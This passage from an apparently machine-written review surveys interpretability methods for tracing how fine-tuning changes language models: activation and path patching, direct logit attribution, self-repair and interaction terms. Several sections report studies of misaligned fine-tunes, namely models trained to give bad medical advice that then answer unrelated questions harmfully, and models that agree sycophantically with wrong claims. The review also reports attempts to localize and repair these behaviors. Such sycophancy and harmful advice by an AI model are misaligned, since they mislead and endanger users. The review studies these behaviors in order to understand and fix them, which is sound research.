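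| Questions | Gain from fine-tuning (nats per token) | Recovered by 5 components | Recovered by 16 components | Share of gain from the end-of-text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

The last column suggests that the apparently strong localization, to five components out of 408, mostly reflects a simple change in behavior. The MMLU and PubMedQA answers are only two tokens long, and most of the gain came from learning to stop after the first token. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance, and the PubMedQA model answered yes to 99.7% of the test questions. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, five components recovered about a third of the gain.

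MLP blocks made up three to five of the top five components on every set of questions. The size of a component's activation change did not reliably predict the effect of copying it. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, copying the five components whose activations had changed most moved the PubMedQA score away from the fine-tuned model's score by 71% of the gain from fine-tuning.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

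The method's name comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, who wanted to know why training on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and then ask for the contents of one. In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the full model when they replaced every other head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

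| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The heads work in stages. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group, the Value Fetchers, uses the position to look up the object and write it to the output. Each group had the same function in all four models.

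Prakash and colleagues looked for the stage that fine-tuning had improved by copying the outputs of one group of attention heads at a time from a fine-tuned model (Goat or FLoat) into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

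The experiment gives good evidence that the improvement passes through the Value Fetchers, but much weaker evidence that training improved these heads themselves. They come last in the chain, so their outputs include any improvement from earlier stages, and copying those outputs would recover the full gain even if the heads' own weights had not changed. The gain from copying the activations of the earlier position heads suggests that some of the improvement did come from earlier stages. Replacing only the Value Fetchers' weights, while keeping their input the same, would measure how much of the gain comes from changes in the heads themselves.

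The improvement may not come only from strengthening the original heads. In Goat, the original 72 heads account for 7 of the 16 points of improvement. Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat and FLoat for circuits from scratch and found about 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original circuit. The copied groups came from these larger circuits. They suspect that the additional heads and better encoding by the shared heads both contributed. They also note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, which is too few to show whether the pattern is typical.

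### Strengthened, rearranged or new

Some later measurements fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that assert a wrong answer. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. But choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model inflates the ratio between these averages, and a line fitted to the early heads has a slope of only 1.33. The base model also received differently worded prompts because it has no chat format.

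*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found more rearrangement. Fine-tuning added and removed connections between components, mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed nearly the same. The analysis kept only the top 5% of connections, so a connection could drop out merely because others had grown stronger. *Circuit Condensation* concludes that fine-tuning can make an earlier localization outdated.

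Copied activations can transfer a behavior only if the receiving model can use them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the attention keys and values of earlier tokens between base and fine-tuned models, while the receiving model chose each new token with its own weights. They tested 12 behaviors in three models. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model generally transferred habits such as always answering in German and, to a substantial degree, tendencies such as giving harmful advice. Skills such as extracting records as JSON or parsing sentences mostly did not transfer, so they needed the fine-tuned weights during generation.

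Copying did transfer entity tracking, which is also a skill, but the Value Fetchers' output is already close to the finished answer, so the base model had little left to compute. Loos and Eberle used LoRA at one learning rate in their main experiments. They found that fine-tuned models rely less on the copied cache when trained at a higher learning rate or with all weights updated.

### A middle-layer peak in Llama-3.2-1B

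Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes a stronger claim, that training on human preferences resides in the middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, of which people had preferred one. The outcome was

log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model raised this margin most in the middle layers. Early and late layers contributed little.

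Chaudhury describes replacing "a single layer's hidden states" while keeping the other layers fixed, but does not specify the token positions or whether the hidden state is the residual stream after the layer or only what the layer adds to it. The interpretation of the peak depends on these details.

Suppose first that the copy replaced the whole stream at every position. This is equivalent to giving the base model the tuned model's early layers, so the curve is cumulative, and only the change from one layer to the next measures a single layer's contribution. If training had changed only layer 8, the curve would be zero before layer 8, jump to the total effect there, and stay level to the end. At the last layer, the copy has to reproduce nearly the full difference between the models, so a small gain there means that the models barely differ on these 80 pairs and there is hardly any trained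 effect to locate. The middle-layer hybrids would then score well above both original models.

Chaudhury's reverse test supports the same conclusion. Copying base activations into the tuned model barely changed the margin, whereas copying the base model's whole final state should have removed nearly all of the total effect.

Copying activations at only some positions can itself create a peak. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, demonstrate this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They copied the residual stream of the original model into the fine-tuned one. When they copied at every position, including each new token, the share of harmful answers fell from 35% to between 0 and 3% at layer 12 and later. When they copied only at the prompt's tokens, the share was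 between 0 and 4% at layers 10 to 18 but returned almost to its original level at later layers. An analyst who saw only the second curve would conclude that the middle layers were special.

If Chaudhury copied only each layer's write, a peak is possible without either problem, but the score would include whatever that layer inherited.

The supporting analyses do little to settle the matter. A regression that predicts the gain from the size of each layer's activation change selects only layer 8, but with a coefficient of −0.18, so a larger change there predicts a smaller gain. Copying only four directions of the activations produces nearly the full effect. Their share of the variance is about 15% according to the text, while the accompanying table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. Controls with random noise and self-copying produce changes near zero, which makes a simple coding error less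 likely. The results support the claim that activations from the tuned model's middle layers can raise the base model's preference for the chosen responses, but not the claim that training put the preference there.

### Repairing bad medical advice

An exploratory study from August 2026 also worked with a bad-medical-advice fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but copied individual components. The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. It shortlisted the 200 units whose weights had changed most and copied each one from the clean model into the harmful one. It then built up a set one unit at a time, rejecting units that disturbed the model's answers to school science questions. The final set was 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model that did not know which condition it was judging rated answers to 36 new medical questions:

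| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful fine-tune with 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Among the 200 shortlisted units, the only ones the search scored, those whose weights had changed most were not the ones that affected behavior (rank correlation −0.167). The study's author suspects that fine-tuning created no new mechanism anywhere, but presents this as an interpretation. A simpler explanation is that the heads passed on harmful information from earlier layers, and the copy worked by blocking it. This follows if the heads kept their original weights. According to the study, the adapter changed the MLP blocks' down matrices.

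The study next averaged the difference between the two models' internal states into a single direction and tested it on 15 questions. Removing the direction from the harmful model cut its unsafe answers from 12 to 5. Adding it to the clean model produced only 2 unsafe answers, compared with none before and 1 for a random direction of the same size. Yet on multiple-choice questions, adding the direction lowered the margin for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction left it at 19.9. The margin alone would therefore suggest that the direction had transferred the behavior to the clean model, even though that model still gave few unsafe answers.

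These numbers come from one training seed, small sets of questions and a language model as judge, and the author asks readers to trust the direction of the effects more than their size. Copying the 17 heads also raised the margin on science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for random heads, so the repair was not limited to medical questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search barely worked until the author loosened one of its limits. The number of safe answers then rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The study leaves open whether copying the same 17 heads from the harmful model would damage the clean one.

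Sharma and Trivedi copied the whole stream in both directions. Copying the clean model's state into the harmful model removed the harmful behavior by the middle layers, but copying the harmful model's state into the clean model installed the behavior only when the state came from near the end, after most of the fine-tuned layers had run. In framing B, a boundary in the middle gives a small pure direct effect and a small pure indirect effect, so most of the behavior there is mediated interaction. That would explain why the behavior is easier to remove than to install, since it needs the fine-tuned layers on both sides of the boundary and breaking either side stops it.

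The apparent depth of the change also depends on which outcome is measured. In a 14-billion-parameter version, copying the clean model's state at layer 20 reduced harmful answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the quality of the medical advice recovered only to 58 on a 100-point scale, compared with 82 for the clean model.

### Sixteen directions at layer 18

An experimenter can also copy part of a stream. Todd, Haklay and colleagues did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), using a model whose trained layer they knew. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" with a LoRA adapter in the MLP block of layer 3. In a second fine-tune, with the adapter in layer 4, they trained the model only to arrange its internal representations of numbers in neat circles, without training it on answers.

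For each prompt, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' states at layer 18 and the last token. They then found the k directions along which these differences were largest overall, and copied only that part of the state:

h_B ← h_B + V_k V_kᵀ (h_F − h_B)

V_k is a matrix whose columns are the k directions, so the added term is the part of the difference that lies along them. Accuracy changed as follows:

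| Directions copied | From the answer-trained model | From the circle-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Todd and colleagues report that copying 16 directions recovered about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. Those percentages are shares of total accuracy, which includes the 36.3% the base model already had. Copying the directions recovered 82% of the gain from fine-tuning for the first model and 88% for the second. Copying 16 random directions had no effect.

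The directions mostly encode the sum of the starting month's number and the offset. Replacing each prompt's copied values with the average over all prompts with the same sum still gave accuracies of 62.9% and 60.5%. Both fine-tunes had visibly sharpened the circles, but copying only the circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the most interpretable change in the representation was not the main source of the improvement.

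All the new weights were in layer 3 or 4, so the changes copied at layer 18 came from those earlier layers. Adapters placed after about layer 14 barely improved accuracy, so a layer can be a good place to copy activations even if training there would not work.

*Specialist Mediators* tested whether copying scores identify good blocks to train by training adapters of equal size in different blocks of Pythia-410M. On GSM8K, blocks chosen by their copying scores reached an average loss of 1.310, slightly worse than randomly chosen blocks (1.278) and a thinner adapter spread over every block (1.227). This was not an entirely fair test of copying, because the paper chose blocks by their attention heads' scores even though MLP blocks had ranked highest.

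## Tracing single paths from a layer to the output

When an experimenter copies a layer's write into another run, every later layer receives the change. The resulting gain therefore combines the write's direct effect with the later layers' responses to it. Path patching separates the two by controlling which later components receive the new write. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John".

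### The algorithm

The method needs two prompts, a sender, and one or more receivers. The sender is the component whose output changes, and the receivers are the later components that get the changed output.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, which in this study contained three unrelated names, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's write from the altered prompt, holding every other attention head at its original value.
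3. Record what reaches each receiver in this run. A receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, insert the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them respond normally, and read the margin.

If the receiver is the final stream, the change in margin is the sender's direct effect. Wang and colleagues first measured direct effects to find a few late heads that raise the correct name's margin. They then made those heads' queries the receivers and found four earlier heads that steer the late heads' attention. They continued backward to find a circuit of 26 heads, which had 87% of the full model's margin when they replaced all other heads' outputs with their averages.

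Wang and colleagues use "direct" in an unusual sense that includes paths from a head through an MLP block to the output, because they held the other attention heads fixed but recomputed the MLP blocks. For layer attribution, the experimenter should hold both attention and MLP blocks fixed, since both belong to the later layers.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends the method to any set of paths. For a network with two layers, it writes out the whole computation:

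output = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path: around both layers, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, and through both. An experimenter can give each x its own value to change one path without changing the other three. The paper shows that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, the part of a treatment's effect that travels along chosen paths. A recanting witness prevents such measurements in patients but not here, because the software keeps separate copies.

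### Path patching between two models

To explain a fine-tune, we keep the prompt fixed and make the sender a layer l with swapped weights.

1. Run the base model and store the stream before every layer, every write, and the scale of the final normalization.
2. Apply layer l's fine-tuned weights to the stored stream. The new write minus the stored one is Δ, the layer's own-weight part.
3. For the direct effect, add Δ to the final stream, keep all later writes at their stored values, and read the margin.
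4. For the effect through one later layer k alone, add Δ to the input of layer k only, recompute its write, and add just the change in that write to the final stream.

In the two-layer example, these steps give the same effects for layer 1 as framing A. Its direct effect is 1, and its effect through layer 2 is 0.5 with the old layer 2 and 1 with the new one. The total is 1.5 with the old layer 2, which is layer 1's put-in gain, and 2 with the new one, which is its take-out loss.

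The frozen write has to come from the same weights as the recomputed one. Otherwise the comparison credits layer 1 with changes that training made to layer 2:

| Layer 2's frozen write | Layer 2's recomputed write | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old weight, old stream) | 1.5 (old weight, new stream) | 0.5 | Layer 1's effect through the old layer 2 |
| 2 (new weight, old stream) | 3 (new weight, new stream) | 1 | Layer 1's effect through the new layer 2 |
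| 1 (old weight, old stream) | 3 (new weight, new stream) | 2 | Layer 2's whole change in write |

The last row is an easy mistake to make, because its two values are the ones that the unmodified base and fine-tuned models produce.

In a transformer, the frozen write can change the direct effect through the final normalization, although it does not in this example. If the fine-tuned model's final stream has twice the scale of the base model's, the same Δ adds half as much to the fine-tuned model's logits. A later layer's response to Δ can also depend on what else it receives. An experimenter therefore has to state which model supplies the sender's input, the frozen writes and the later layers' weights. Taking all three from the base model splits the put-in gain into direct and mediated parts, and taking all three from the fine-tuned model splits the take-out loss the same way.

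### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution computes every layer's direct contribution from a single run. Most current models use a final normalization called RMSNorm, for which the formula is

contribution of layer l = (write_l · d) / σ

Here σ is the scale by which the normalization divides the final stream. The vector d is the direction in the stream that raises the margin, calculated as the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, multiplied by the normalization's learned gains. The contributions of all the layers and the starting vector add up to the margin. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that if σ stays fixed, a layer's contribution equals the direct effect of its write compared with a write of zero.

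If we compute this for both models and subtract, the differences in the two-layer example are the changes in write, 1 and 2, which add up to the total effect of 3. Even with this exact sum, the subtraction does not fully separate the layers' contributions, because layer 2's figure still includes its inherited part and the interaction, and layer 1's leaves out everything it causes through layer 2.

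The error is larger in the imaginary JSON model. Layer 5 has no direct effect at the last token, so the subtraction attributes the whole change to later layers that training never changed. The late MLP blocks in Zhou's released models showed a similar gap between their direct contributions and the effect of their updates alone.

To get the direct effect of a layer's own new weights, we have to hold its input, d and σ fixed:

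[f_F(h_B) − f_B(h_B)] · d / σ_B

This is the direct effect from step 3 with the scale held at its base value. It still omits the layer's effect through later layers.

### What the final normalization adds

Whether to hold σ fixed can matter even for a small change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for a head with no later layers after it:

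change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S and S′ are the scales before and after the intervention. Suppose the original logit is 15, removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it enlarges every other contribution.

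Holding the normalization scale σ fixed keeps the contributions additive but ignores how σ responds to the change. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead swaps a component's output just before the final normalization, so σ is recomputed from the new residual stream. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that patching one component usually changes the scale only slightly because the last layers mostly determine it, but they warn that deleting a component in those layers could change it a lot.

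In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) removed all normalization from GPT-2 models, which makes direct logit attribution exact, but they had to fine-tune the models to do it. Applying this method to a model that is already fine-tuned would add a second fine-tune, whose effects could mix with those of the first. Reporting the margin both with σ fixed and with σ recomputed is an easier check.

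### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind with 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They wanted to know how the model turns the content of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D. They used six MMLU topics on which the model did well, and scored each component by its direct effect on the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four letters.

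Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects. To measure their total effects, Lieberum and colleagues copied each component's activation from a prompt with one correct letter into a run on another prompt, then recomputed all the later layers.

The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the highest direct effects had much lower total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation but suspected that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong. They also mentioned the fixed scale and the mixing of activations from two prompts as possible causes.

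By contrast, a head in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It moves information about the right answer's content to the last token, where later heads use it to choose the letter. Ranking components by direct effect would therefore understate this head's importance. The comparison probably understates how common such cases are, because it covers only components that Lieberum and colleagues selected for their high direct effect.

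Copying all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance. But these components are near the end of the computation, so their activations already contain the answer that earlier layers computed, as do those of the Value Fetchers in the entity-tracking study.

### Self-repair after a layer is removed

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with its value from other prompts and measured how much the logit of the model's preferred token fell. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose the layer's original output.

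When McGrath and colleagues removed an important attention layer, later layers made up for part of its lost contribution. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

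Compensation also depended on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers had only direct effects because little came after them. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. When Wang and colleagues had earlier removed the main heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. They had guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the cause. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding compensation in a model trained without dropout.

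Rushing and Nanda later removed individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found compensation in many later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. On average, the final normalization compensated for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. Some of the remaining compensation came from small groups of neurons that normally oppose the head's output and oppose it less when the head is removed. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

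Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one can. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of this signal from its normal value (1) through zero to its opposite (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other small units supported the correct answer. Their formula for a unit is

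contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

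On this account, the counterweights oppose the signal all along, and their opposition shrinks when an experimenter removes it, so nothing new switches on. The evidence is good for this task, but Ahmad and colleagues picked the units because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for a different task and measure.

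Compensation also occurs after changes to weights, which are closer to what happens in a fine-tune. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, though the test used a deliberately poor version of the procedure. In a test that instead removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, later components restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLP blocks outside the group that normally suppresses the answer.

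### How later layers can hide or reverse an effect

If counterweights respond to added signals as they do to removed ones, they also affect the attribution of a fine-tune. Suppose training makes an early layer write a stronger signal. Unchanged later layers that already oppose this signal will then oppose it more, which gives the early layer a negative mediated effect. Ahmad and colleagues did not test strengths above the normal value, so this is an extrapolation from their results.

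The two-layer example shows the possible outcomes. Layer 1's new weight always adds 1 directly, and layer 2 writes v times whatever it receives:

| v | Direct effect of layer 1 | Effect through layer 2 | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

A weight swap measures the full effect, shown in the last column, so layer 1 would appear to have no effect in the third row and a harmful effect in the fourth. Direct logit attribution would show the same contribution of 1 in all four rows. An engineer deciding whether to revert layer 1 needs the full effect, but a full effect of zero would mislead someone asking whether training put anything relevant into that layer.

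Fine-tuning can also change the counterweight v. If v moves from −1 to −0.2, layer 1's new weight adds nothing in the base model but 0.8 in the fine-tuned one. The put-in design then shows no effect from layer 1, even though the layer's direct effect is the same in both models.

A mediated effect can be the sum of opposing effects along different paths. If one later layer adds 0.5 in response to layer 1 and another subtracts 0.5, the mediated effect is zero, and only measuring each path separately will reveal the two effects.

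Laubrock reports a case in which part of a fine-tune had a larger effect than the whole. On a test with textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Copying the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12, only at the tokens after the summary, lowered the base model's score to −0.48, a drop nearly twice the difference between the two models. The fine-tune's remaining changes must therefore offset about half of this drop, but the experiment does not show which layers are responsible.

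### Path patching as mediation analysis

Path patching is close to formal mediation analysis, but the two differ in what they usually leave open:

| | Formal mediation | Path patching, two prompts | Path patching, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change from a = 0 to a = 1 | The altered prompt, acting through the sender | One layer's weight change |
| Mediator | A named variable or block of variables | The receivers | The later layers that receive the new write |
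| Reference run | Untreated for pure effects, treated for total ones | Usually the original prompt | Either model, by choice |
| Interaction | A separate term | Left out if the experimenter changes one path at a time | Left out in the same way, and the later layers' weights add further interactions |
| Number of paths | Often two, one direct and one indirect | Any chosen set | Up to 2^(L−l) from layer l in a model of L layers |

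The two-prompt and two-model procedures differ in what the sender's new write includes, which the treatment row does not show. With two prompts, the write includes changes inherited from earlier components that read the altered prompt. The two-model procedure excludes these changes because it applies the sender's new weights to a fixed input.

Methods also differ in which indirect effect they measure. McGrath and colleagues define it as the effect of changing all later components while the treated one keeps its original value, which is the pure indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* subtracts the pure direct effect from the total effect, which leaves the total indirect effect. For a single layer with all later writes as the mediator, the two indirect effects differ only if the final normalization changes with its input.

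*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* reverses the usual test by changing all the paths that are unimportant under a hypothesis and checking whether the output stays the same. If it does, the unchanged paths are sufficient for the behavior, but they may not be the only ones that contribute to it. The paper compares this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority settles the result and the remaining voters look irrelevant.

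### Counting the paths

A path can go either through or around each layer, so a model with L layers has 2^L paths from input to output, which is 4 for two layers and about 4.3 billion for 32. There are 2^(L−l) paths from layer l's write to the output, and only one of them is direct. For layer 5 of a 32-layer model, that is about 134 million paths.

The number of paths grows further if we count each head separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, and then go through the MLP block or bypass it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12 paths in total, or about 95 quadrillion, before we distinguish between token positions.

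Most of these paths probably matter little, but a short list of paths can still leave out much of the behavior. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. A score of 0% meant that an account did no better than treating these heads as irrelevant, and 100% meant that it reproduced the model's loss on every example. The simplest version of the account scored 28.2%. Adding paths that carry information about nearby and repeated tokens raised the score to 73.5%, so even in a very small model, much of the behavior depended on paths that the simple account omits.

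### Isolating whole paths

Most automated searches score edges, the connections between two components. This mixes paths together. Suppose that layer 1's write rises by 1 in a three-layer model, and that layers 2 and 3 each write half of what they receive:

| Path from layer 1 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 1 |
| Through layer 2 only | 0.5 |
| Through layer 3 only | 0.5 |
| Through layer 2, then layer 3 | 0.25 |

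Patching the edge from layer 1 to layer 2 and letting the model continue gives 0.75, because layer 2's changed write reaches the output both directly and through layer 3. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, separate the two. For a path through components a, b and c, they compute a change at each step and pass it only to the next component:

Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

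Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Each x is a component's input in the original run, and x′_a is the first component's input in the altered run. Adding only Δ_c to the final stream gives the effect of that path. Setting Δ_a to −f_a(x_a) removes the path instead of altering it. The same steps work for a fine-tune if Δ_a is the part of the studied layer's output change that comes from its own weights. In the example, these steps give 0.5 for the path through layer 2 only.

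Testing every path is impossible, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits and extend a partial path only if its score exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends, which can be false when later layers compensate. If two extensions of a partial path contribute +3 and −3 logits, the partial path can score near zero, and the search would drop both.

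On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in a public benchmark for finding circuits. The table gives their circuit performance ratio, for which higher is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5, names | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
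|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| IPE, altered prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Patching single edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

With altered prompts, IPE nearly matched edge patching on GPT-2 small but did far worse on Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges in the deeper model, which has many more possible paths. The benchmark also tests IPE only indirectly, because it scores edges rather than paths. The researchers had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths that contain it, which loses the distinction between individual paths.

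Starting the attribution from one late layer avoids most of this search. Layer 29 of a 32-layer model has only eight paths to the output if each layer counts as one unit, so an experimenter can measure all of them.

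## Handling effects that do not add up across layers

The layers' effects may not add up to the total effect, even after an experimenter traces every path from every layer. In the two-layer example, the individual updates account for 2.5 of the total effect of 3, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the interaction between them. In a deeper model, any group of layers can interact this way, and there are far more groups than layers.

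### Expanding the total effect over groups of layers

Each of the 2^L combinations of base and fine-tuned layers has a margin Y(S), where S is, as before, the set of layers with fine-tuned weights. The interaction of a group S is

I(S) = Σ_(R⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|R|) Y(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of S, including the empty set and S itself. The sign is positive if R has an even number of layers fewer than S and negative otherwise. For one layer, I is the put-in gain. For two layers it is Y(i,j) − Y(i) − Y(j) + Y(none), and for three it is whatever remains of the joint gain after subtracting the three single gains and the three pair interactions. The terms for all groups add up exactly to the total effect:

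Y(all) − Y(none) = Σ I(i) + Σ I(i,j) + Σ I(i,j,k) + …

To see the higher terms, add a third layer to the example that writes w times whatever it receives. The output becomes (1 + u)(1 + v)(1 + w). If fine-tuning also raises w from 0.5 to 1, the output rises from 4.5 to 12, a total effect of 7.5:

| Group of layers | Term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
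| 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.25 |

The single gains now make up 70% of the total effect, compared with 83% for two layers. This share falls faster with depth when each layer's change is larger. If each of 32 layers multiplies the output by 1.01, the single gains make up 85% of the total effect, and adding the pairs brings the share to 99%. If each layer multiplies the output by 1.1, singles and pairs together make up only 41%. A transformer does not simply multiply its layers' effects, but the example shows why ignoring groups of three or more layers is safer after a light fine-tune.

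Measuring the effect of each layer alone and every pair of layers in a 32-layer model requires testing 530 models, including the original and the fully fine-tuned model. Subtracting the single-layer effects and pairwise interactions from the total effect gives the combined size of all larger interactions, but does not identify which groups of layers produce them.

Comparing single layers with groups of layers takes less compute, but the results are easy to misread. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a model trained on human preferences with a variant trained with a penalty at layer 17 that made it less sycophantic. Moving one layer's weights from the variant into the original model recovered up to 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, and moving five adjacent layers recovered up to 76%. These results are compatible with a positive interaction,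 a negative one or none, because the separate effects of the five layers could add up to as much as 100%. Determining which requires comparing the 76% with the sum of the single-layer results for the same five layers.

### Dividing one effect among several mediators

The expansion divides the total effect among changes in weights. Dividing one effect among the paths it takes through later layers is harder, because the number of paths grows much faster than the number of layers. Daniel and colleagues count four paths for a treatment with two ordered mediators: around both, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. While we measure one path, each of the other three can be set to its treated or untreated value, so each path's effect has eight versions, for a total of 32 effects.

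Choosing one version for each path gives 8^4 = 4,096 possible sums, and only 24 of them equal the total effect. Each of the 24 corresponds to one of the 4! orders in which we could switch the four paths from untreated to treated. Three ordered mediators have eight paths, so they have 8! = 40,320 decompositions. If there are two mediators and neither affects the other, the path through both disappears, leaving three paths and six decompositions.

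Daniel and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the number of decompositions. An analyst can keep only those in which the effect of greatest interest is evaluated with all other paths untreated, merge the path through both mediators with one of the single-mediator paths, or average over all 24. They recommend reporting the spread along with the average.

The choice of decomposition may not matter in practice. In a study of 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. The part that passed only through a liver enzyme was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in all eight versions, and the direct part was between 5.07 and 5.25 mmHg. The data showed little evidence of interactions, so all 24 decompositions gave similar results.

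### Interventional effects

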